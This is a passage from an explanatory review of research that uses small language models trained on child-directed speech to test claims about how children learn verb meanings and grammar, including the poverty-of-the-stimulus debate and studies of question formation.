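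Other research suggests that models trained on shuffled text may have learned more than such a test shows. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes masked models that learned from shuffled words and still did reasonably well on ordinary language tasks after further training on them. But Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that several language tasks depend on word order, often so much that further training can't make up for its absence. They also found that shuffled models keep some information about order, partly because researchers had shuffled whole words, which left the pieces of longer words in sequence. Zhu and colleagues also shuffled whole words.

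Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the shuffled models a little extra training on normal sentences that contain none of the test verbs. If their scores on those verbs then rose sharply, the models had learned the verbs from shuffled text and needed only to adapt to normal word order. If the scores barely changed, the missing word order had kept the models from learning the verbs.

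Even without that help, the shuffled models did fairly well. The one that Padovani and colleagues trained on speech to children still chose the right verb about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is about 70% of the intact model's advantage over guessing, so much of what these tests measure can be learned from which words occur together. Some of that may still be syntax, since neither change removed "to", "that" and "if" from the sentences, and these words are good clues to verbs like "want" and "know".

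### Does choosing the right verb show that a model knows its meaning?

The test's design may also favour syntax. In "if you don't want a new mother", the alternative "listen" is wrong because English doesn't allow "listen a new mother", whatever the speaker means. A model can reject it by knowing which verbs take an object, which it learns mainly from word order. The test chooses its alternatives at random from verbs of similar frequency, so many of them are probably ungrammatical in the same way. What the researchers call verb meaning is therefore partly grammatical fit, so it is no surprise that a model without word order does badly on the test.

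A better test of meaning would use verbs that fit the same sentences, such as "freeze" and "burn". Gillette and colleagues point out that syntax does not distinguish hot from cold. Only the content words could show that people freeze peas and burn toast. Replacement would probably do more damage than shuffling on such pairs. If so, structure would teach a model what kind of verb a word is, and the other words would teach it which verb of that kind. That would agree with Gillette's results, where adding the real nouns to the structure raised the students' score from 51.7% to 75%.

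Zhu and colleagues defend prediction as a stand-in for meaning. They rely on a long-standing idea in linguistics that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and they note that the adults in Gillette's experiment also showed their understanding by naming the right verb. But those adults already knew what wanting is. A model that predicts "want" rather than "push" has learned how people use "want", and the test doesn't show whether it has connected the word to a person's desires.

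Despite this limit, the experiment shows that ordinary speech to children contains regular links between verbs and sentence structure, which a general-purpose network can learn without built-in rules about language. Naigles had shown in the laboratory that children can use such links with invented verbs. The network's success doesn't establish whether children rely on them for "want" and "think", and Zhu and colleagues say that their results don't show that people and models use the same mechanism.

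### A new verb in one kind of sentence

Naigles presented children with a new verb in one kind of sentence and observed how they interpreted it. Kanishka Misra and Najoung Kim did something similar with language models in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, but they wanted to use the models as biologists use laboratory animals, to find predictions worth testing on people.

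The researchers chose verbs of giving. English speakers can say "Mikaylah gave a treat to Luna" (the prepositional form) or "Mikaylah gave Luna a treat" (the double-object form). Many verbs allow both forms, but "donate" doesn't, since "I donated the library the book" sounds wrong. Children often use a new verb in a form they have never heard it in, so they need some way to learn which verbs don't allow both.

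Misra and Kim trained small left-to-right models on the 4.2 million words of training text in AO-CHILDES. Before the main experiment, the models had to pass several checks. One check used 26 verbs that occur in only one of the two forms in the training text. In adult English, 12 of these verbs, such as "deliver", can also take the other form, while the other 14, such as "say", usually cannot. The models accepted the missing form more readily for the first group, so they must have learned which verbs were flexible from other features of the sentences. However, the researchers had used this test to choose the models' settings, so the result is better evidence that some models of this kind have the right tendency than that all of them would.

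To teach the models a new verb, the researchers added "pilked" to their vocabulary with a random list of numbers. The models read it in one short passage, such as "Do you see Jenny with the ball? Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants." Training adjusted only the numbers for "pilked". The researchers then tested the models on real sentences from held-back transcripts, replacing the original verb with "pilked". These sentences used the form that the passage had not, as in "I pilked you a present". The higher the probability the models gave these sentences, the more they had extended the verb to its new form.

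### Known results first, then predictions

Before looking for anything new, Misra and Kim checked whether the models behaved like children in three published experiments.

- Conwell and Demuth (2007) found that three-year-olds who learned a new verb in the double-object form also used it in the prepositional form, but rarely went the other way. The models showed the same asymmetry.
- Arunachalam (2017) found that children understood a new verb in the double-object form better if they had first heard it in the prepositional form. The models also did better this way. (A caption in the paper states the reverse, probably by mistake.)
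- Two studies of children together suggest that it makes no difference whether the thing given is alive, when children learn the verb from the double-object form. It made no reliable difference to the models either.

The second of the three matches is the strongest, because the researchers tested both groups of models on the same sentences. For the first, they compared the models' probabilities for two different sets of sentences, 95 in the prepositional form and 160 in the double-object form. The prepositional sentences may be easier to predict, word for word, whatever the models learned about "pilked". Subtracting the probability each sentence had before the models read the new verb would remove this problem. The third match is the absence of a difference, which a model that had learned nothing about living things would also show.

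Misra and Kim then varied the passage that introduced the verb. They changed the length of the two phrases after the verb, and whether each phrase was a pronoun, named something living, was definite ("the ball" rather than "a ball") or referred to something already mentioned. This gave 756 workable combinations for each form.

English speakers tend to put short phrases about familiar things first, and they more often give things to people than people to things. The researchers turned these tendencies into a score:

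$$\text{score} = R + T + \operatorname{sign}(d)\,(1 + \ln |d|).$$

$R$ is the number of the four yes-or-no features on which the receiver fits the usual pattern, and $T$ is the same count for the thing given. The difference $d$ is the number of words in the second phrase minus the number in the first, and the last term applies only when the lengths differ. "Laura pilked her a box with blocks" fits on all eight features and its second phrase is three words longer, so it scores $8 + 1 + \ln 3 \approx 10.1$. "Mark pilked a cup with water her" fits on none and its second phrase is three words shorter, so it scores about −2.1.

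The better the first sentence fitted the usual pattern, the more the models extended the verb to the other form. Misra and Kim compared this measure of fit with 127 alternatives that reversed some of the preferences, and it predicted the models' behaviour best in both directions. The phrase straight after the verb mattered about three times as much as the one after that.

They explain the first result by *preemption*, in which hearing one form where you would expect another suggests that the expected form isn't allowed. If someone says "Jenny pilked a ball with stars to me", where English speakers normally prefer "pilked me a ball with stars", a learner may conclude that "pilk" doesn't allow the second form. "Jenny pilked it to a girl with long hair" doesn't support that conclusion, because the form with "to" is the natural choice there.

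This leads to two predictions about children. They should extend a new verb more readily after hearing it in a natural sentence than in an awkward one, and the first phrase after the verb should matter more than the second. Misra and Kim sketch experiments to test both. A child would hear the verb in one form and then, for example, choose which of two scenes matches a sentence in the other form. The current version of their paper still lists both predictions as untested.

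The first result could also have a simpler explanation. Awkward sentences may just be poor examples, so the models learn less about "pilked" and give it a lower probability everywhere. Preemption predicts that an awkward prepositional sentence lowers the probability of the double-object form in particular. Misra and Kim could check for the simpler explanation with their existing models by measuring whether awkward sentences also make the verb less likely in new sentences of the *same* form. This would be worth doing before anyone recruits three-year-olds, since the two explanations call for different experiments.

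## What a model's success or failure can prove about children

Misra and Kim used models to find predictions, which only experiments with children can confirm. Other researchers hope that models alone can show whether children need built-in knowledge to learn what they learn. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, worked out when a model can show this. They write mostly about grammar, where the dispute is oldest, but their reasoning also applies to the assumptions that Markman thinks children bring to new words.

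### The argument from success

Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the sentences children hear fit many different grammars. Children still end up with the right one, so he concluded that something inborn guides them. Linguists call this the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. Markman argues for constraints in a similar way, since a scene fits too many meanings of a new word and children settle on a sensible one anyway.

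A network can test such a claim. Warstadt and Bowman use the word *advantage* for anything in the learner or its surroundings that makes success more likely. To find out whether a learner needs a particular advantage, researchers remove it, train a network without it and test for the behaviour. If the network succeeds, the result applies to children on three conditions:

1. The network's input was no richer than a child's.
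2. The network's design did not contain a substitute for the missing advantage.
3. The network acquired the same behaviour as children, and not a shortcut that happens to pass the test.

A network's training text doesn't have to match what a child hears, because success with poorer input makes the argument stronger. Suppose someone claims that children must hear an irregular plural such as "geese" at least 50 times to learn that it is plural. Researchers could delete examples from the text until each such word occurs fewer than 50 times, and the remaining text might also be full of grammatical mistakes. If the network learns the plurals anyway, the mistakes make its success stronger evidence against the claim. If it fails, researchers can't tell whether the missing examples or the mistakes caused the failure.

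In practice, children and models each have advantages over the other. Warstadt and Bowman credit children with sight, touch, conversation and intonation, and typical models with more text, edited writing, punctuation and a larger working memory. A model trained on five million words of CHILDES loses most of the advantage of more text and edited writing, but it still gets its words already separated and is usually trained on them many times.

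A substitute hidden in the design is harder to rule out. Warstadt and Bowman define a learner's innate advantage for some piece of knowledge as

$$A(L, H^*) = \sum_{e \,:\, L(e) \in H^*} P(e),$$

where $e$ is a possible learning environment, $P(e)$ is how likely that environment is, $L(e)$ is what learner $L$ concludes from it, and $H^*$ is the set of acceptable conclusions. Suppose there are three kinds of home, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A learner that reaches the right rule only in the first kind has an advantage of 0.5, and one that reaches it in the first two has 0.8. A learner born with the rule has 1.

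By this definition, a network that could learn almost anything may have less of an advantage than one that chooses among a few English-like grammars. But nobody can measure this quantity for children, because that would require knowing what they would conclude in environments they never grow up in. Warstadt and Bowman rely instead on evidence that untrained networks lack several human-like biases, including a preference for rules based on sentence structure. They judge, plausibly but without measuring it, that an infant is more inclined towards valid grammatical rules than an untrained network is.

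A model can also pass a carefully designed test by using a shortcut. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore and colleagues point out that a network could pass their test of English questions by always moving the *last* auxiliary of a statement to the front. In "the boy who has talked can read", the last auxiliary, "can", is also the right one to move.

Even if all three conditions hold, a model's success shows only that a child *could* learn words without the advantage. Warstadt and Bowman note that something learnable may still be innate, because a child born with useful knowledge has a head start over one who must learn it. So the networks that learned a shape bias from a few dozen examples weaken the claim that children must be born with one. The evidence that real children can learn it comes from the toddlers Smith and colleagues taught.

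### Why failure is harder to interpret

A network's failure would show that children need some built-in rule only if the network had every other advantage a child has. Nobody can build such a network. Researchers can take advantages away from a network much more easily than they can give it a child's senses, body and family, so Warstadt and Bowman expect to learn more from successes than from failures.

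When a network trained on speech to children fails to learn something, there are at least four possible reasons:

- The words alone may lack the information. Children may get it from intonation, from what they see or from how people respond to them.
- The network may have had too little text, even if the text contained the right kind of evidence.
- The network's design or its training task may be unsuited to finding the evidence.
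- The test may have missed what the network learned, or asked for something that children can't do either.

A single network's failure is consistent with all four explanations. Cacioli's models, for instance, showed no mutual exclusivity in a test that had no objects, so they may have lacked information, or the test may have been wrong for them. To separate the explanations, researchers have to change one thing at a time. Two studies of how networks learn English questions show what happens when several things change at once.

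### Two studies of questions

The networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained on CHILDES preferred questions that follow a rule based on word order, which moves the first auxiliary. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary. In "the dog who has seen a boy did try", the first auxiliary is "has" and the main one is "did", so the correct question is "did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Almost every question that children hear fits both rules.

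Yedetore and colleagues tested two kinds of network, an LSTM and a Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and BERT. Both learned the text well, with a perplexity of about 20 on new sentences, compared with 24 for a model that counts sequences of five words. The researchers then gave the networks six versions of each question and recorded which one had the highest probability. It was usually of the form "has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which begins with the wrong auxiliary. Only two of the six versions could come from a rule based purely on sentence structure. Both put "did" at the front, and one also left "did" in its original place. One of these two was the most probable version only 26% of the time for the LSTM and 27% for the Transformer, while random choice would give 33%.

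The question the networks preferred sounds wrong only because "has" doesn't go with "try", eight words later. A network that lost track of the first word would make this mistake whatever rule it had learned. The second experiment partly avoids this problem because the networks had to turn a statement into a question. They were trained on 10,870 such pairs from real conversations, and they nearly always chose the right first word for new questions of the ordinary kind. When the two rules gave different questions, the networks followed the word-order rule more often.

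The models didn't consistently form questions by moving the first auxiliary. They usually did so with some pairs of auxiliaries, but with others they chose the same word wherever it stood, and with still others they began the question with an auxiliary that wasn't in the statement. It is therefore too simple to say that they learned the wrong rule.

Yedetore and colleagues conclude that a learner can predict the text well without learning the right rule. Either some general-purpose learners can learn it from speech to children, or only learners with a built-in preference for sentence structure can. They lean towards the second possibility because, in their view, LSTMs and Transformers are the best general-purpose learners of text available and should have learned the rule if the speech contained clear evidence for it.

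*How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) makes that harder to accept. The study used T5 networks, which read a whole input before writing an output. A network trained on speech to children began the question with the main auxiliary 73% of the time when the rules gave different results. The same network trained instead on twice as many words of Wikipedia did so 46% of the time. Networks trained on speech to children also did better than those trained on Wikipedia at all eight sizes tested.

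The table compares the two studies. Its percentages for the earlier networks come from a September 2026 review of this research by Bazin and colleagues.

| | Yedetore and colleagues | Mueller and Linzen |
|---|---|---|
| Words of CHILDES for general training | 8.5 million | 5 million |
| Network | LSTM with 2 layers, or Transformer with 4 | T5 design with 8 layers for reading and 8 for writing |
| General training task | predict the next word | restore hidden stretches of text |
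| Practice at forming questions | 10,870 pairs from conversations | 100,000 constructed pairs |
| Right auxiliary first when the rules disagree | LSTM 15%, Transformer 26% | 73% |

Too little text can't fully explain the earlier failure, since the more successful network had less. Depth matters but doesn't fully explain the difference either. Mueller and Linzen's network scored 58% with four layers each in the encoder and decoder, and 49% with two, which is still well above the earlier results. The remaining possible explanations are the T5 design, the training task and the 100,000 practice pairs. Researchers could separate these by giving each kind of network both sets of practice pairs.

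No child gets 100,000 statements matched with their questions. But every practice pair fitted both rules, so the practice couldn't have taught the network which rule to prefer. Earlier studies had found that similar networks without general training did not choose the structural rule. The preference must therefore have come mostly from the text, and this is the kind of success Warstadt and Bowman's argument depends on.

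The evidence that speech to children is *better* for this than other text is weaker. Mueller and Linzen trained each network on the general text only once. They trained the Wikipedia networks for the number of steps at which the CHILDES network did best on their tests, which may have been the wrong number for the Wikipedia networks. The Wikipedia results are also erratic, with a score of 27% after 100 million words. Adding CHILDES to those 100 million words didn't help.

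Mueller and Linzen say their networks acquire a bias towards sentence structure, but a second test makes that doubtful. The networks also had to turn sentences like "the salamander behind the ravens applauded the peacock" into the passive, which requires moving "the peacock" and not "the ravens". The network that scored 27% on questions after 100 million words of Wikipedia scored 98% on this. A general preference for structure should have helped with both. In their examples, the right noun is the first one after the verb, so a network could do well on passives without learning anything about structure.

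### How the claims have held up

*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the organisers of the BabyLM challenge, makes the fullest case for studying models trained on a human amount of text. It argues that a network can refute a poverty-of-the-stimulus claim only if it lacks the relevant advantages over people. Large commercial models don't meet this requirement because they are trained on vast amounts of text, probably including linguistics textbooks. Wilcox and colleagues don't think that receiving text already divided into words is a serious enough advantage to undermine an argument about grammar.

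They offer the first challenge as evidence that models trained on a human-scale amount of language can learn a lot. Its winner, ELC-BERT, trained on 100 million words and scored 85% on the BLiMP grammar tests, about the same as Llama 2, a commercial model trained on trillions of words. The entrants also did as well on the constructions discussed in poverty-of-the-stimulus debates as on the others.

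ELC-BERT is a poor model of how a child learns, however, because it went through its 100 million words more than 450 times. Someone who heard 13,000 words a day would need about 9,500 years to hear that many. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained it with 20 passes, its BLiMP score barely fell, to 83%, but its score on a test of whether a network uses structural rather than superficial rules fell from 0.47 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 means always structural and −1 always superficial. They acknowledge that the models don't learn in a cognitively plausible way, and that BabyLM models often write repetitive or nonsensical text.

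Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical. They compared studies that trained models on up to 100 million words and found none that consistently reached human level, which they put at roughly 90% on tests of choosing the better of two sentences. On a newer test built from poverty-of-the-stimulus examples, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words, mostly of transcribed speech, scored 65%. On questions, GPT-2 did little better than guessing, even when trained on 50 million words.

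The two reviews looked at different models and different sentences, which may be why this result seems to contradict the finding that BabyLM entrants did equally well on the disputed constructions. Like Mueller and Linzen's models, many of the strongest BabyLM models fill in hidden words, while GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it. Bazin and colleagues found that models that fill in hidden words do better on grammar tests. So the results on questions may depend on the training task as much as on the training text.

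Bazin and colleagues' evidence supports their conclusion that small models have neither refuted nor confirmed the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. It also shows that Steven Piantadosi went too far in 2023 when he titled a paper "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". His examples were large models, which do not meet the input condition.

The review's other main conclusion, that speech to children has no consistent effect on what models learn, is less reliable. Padovani and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models on equal amounts of text and reported that the one trained on speech to children scored 76% on the Zorro grammar test and the one trained on Wikipedia scored 69%. The review gives both a Zorro score of 61%, which it also lists as their BLiMP score, so someone probably copied it into the wrong table. The GPT-2 that scored 65% on the newer test also outscored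 one trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia, which scored 49%. The effect does vary between tests and designs, but the review understates it.

Bazin and colleagues also argue that if networks learned as infants do, making their training text more like an infant's input should change the results. Since it often doesn't, they infer that networks and infants work differently. That follows only if speech addressed to children makes a big difference to children too, but they cite evidence that Tsimane' children hear very little of it. Networks and infants probably do work differently, but this is weak evidence for it.

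### What the models are for

Researchers who agree about these results still disagree about how to use the models. Bazin and colleagues distinguish two main uses. Eva Portelance and Masoud Jasbi, in a 2024 review, treat networks as proofs of concept that show which ideas matter for performing a task, and Warstadt and Bowman's argument is of this kind. Emmanuel Dupoux wants to reverse-engineer the infant by building a system that learns what infants learn under similar conditions. This second use requires the model to resemble a child, whereas a proof of concept can be very different from a child as long as it has no unfair advantage.

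In a 2025 article, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald urge linguists to "stop worrying and love the language models". Bazin and colleagues count them among those who think that models refute the poverty of the stimulus, and reply that experiments with small models don't support this view.

On a more modest view, a network can be useful without closely resembling a child. *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023), a commentary on large language models, values them as a practical tool and a point of comparison, not as detailed models of how people process language. One reason it gives is that no animal has language, so researchers cannot study it in animals as they do vision. Misra and Kim's experiments with "pilked" fit this view well, because their predictions would be worth testing on children even if the models learned in a completely different way from children.

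Other researchers use the networks to defend the idea of innate knowledge. In *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022) write that the argument's weakness has always been that it is hard to judge what conclusions children's input supports, and that networks offer a way to judge this. They later tested Yedetore's networks on pairs such as "which article did you file without reading?" and the ungrammatical "which article did you file the report without reading?" According to Bazin and colleagues, the Transformer preferred the grammatical sentence 31% of the time and the LSTM 49%. On another construction, the Transformer scored 69% and the LSTM 21%.

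Guessing would give 50%, so the LSTM's score of 21% means that it usually chose the wrong sentence. It must have learned a misleading pattern, perhaps that a verb like "read" usually has an object after it. These results are good evidence that the two networks didn't learn the constructions from 8.5 million words, but much weaker evidence that the constructions can't be learned from what children hear, because a network can fail for other reasons.

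Some critics think the models learn in the wrong way. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, found that larger models judge grammar better but still don't respond to ungrammatical sentences as people do. They name three differences between human and machine learning: the type of evidence, the poverty of the stimulus, and the models' lack of access to what words refer to. The last is a serious objection to any claim that a text-only model has learned what "cup" means. It is weaker against models trained on video from a child's camera, which link words to things, though crudely.

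Prediction may also be a poor stand-in for what people do when they listen or read. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that large models now predict the next word so well that their predictions no longer resemble people's, because the models remember far more text and keep a nearly perfect record of the preceding words. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) partly disagrees, having found that predictions taken from the inner layers of larger models match human reading better. Both studies concern adults. Small models trained on transcripts don't remember too much text, but they still keep a better record of the preceding words than a two-year-old can, since a network reading a CHILDES conversation can look back at every earlier word within its context limit.

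Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued in a 2025 talk, *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, that networks and children differ so much in training and resources that the networks' successes don't threaten the idea of innate linguistic knowledge. He thinks the networks' overall record points to the importance of such knowledge. The mismatch is a fair objection to successes like ELC-BERT's, which depended on far more reading than a child could do. But it also makes the failures weak evidence. A network without a child's eyes, ears and parents may fail because it lacks those, so its failure can't show that it needed innate grammar.

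A more direct test would be to build the proposed knowledge into a network and measure how much less speech it then needs. If a network with a built-in preference for whole objects learned its first 50 nouns from a tenth of the recordings it needed without it, that would show how much such a preference helps a learner. Researchers would still have to test infants who know hardly any words to find out whether children start with this preference.
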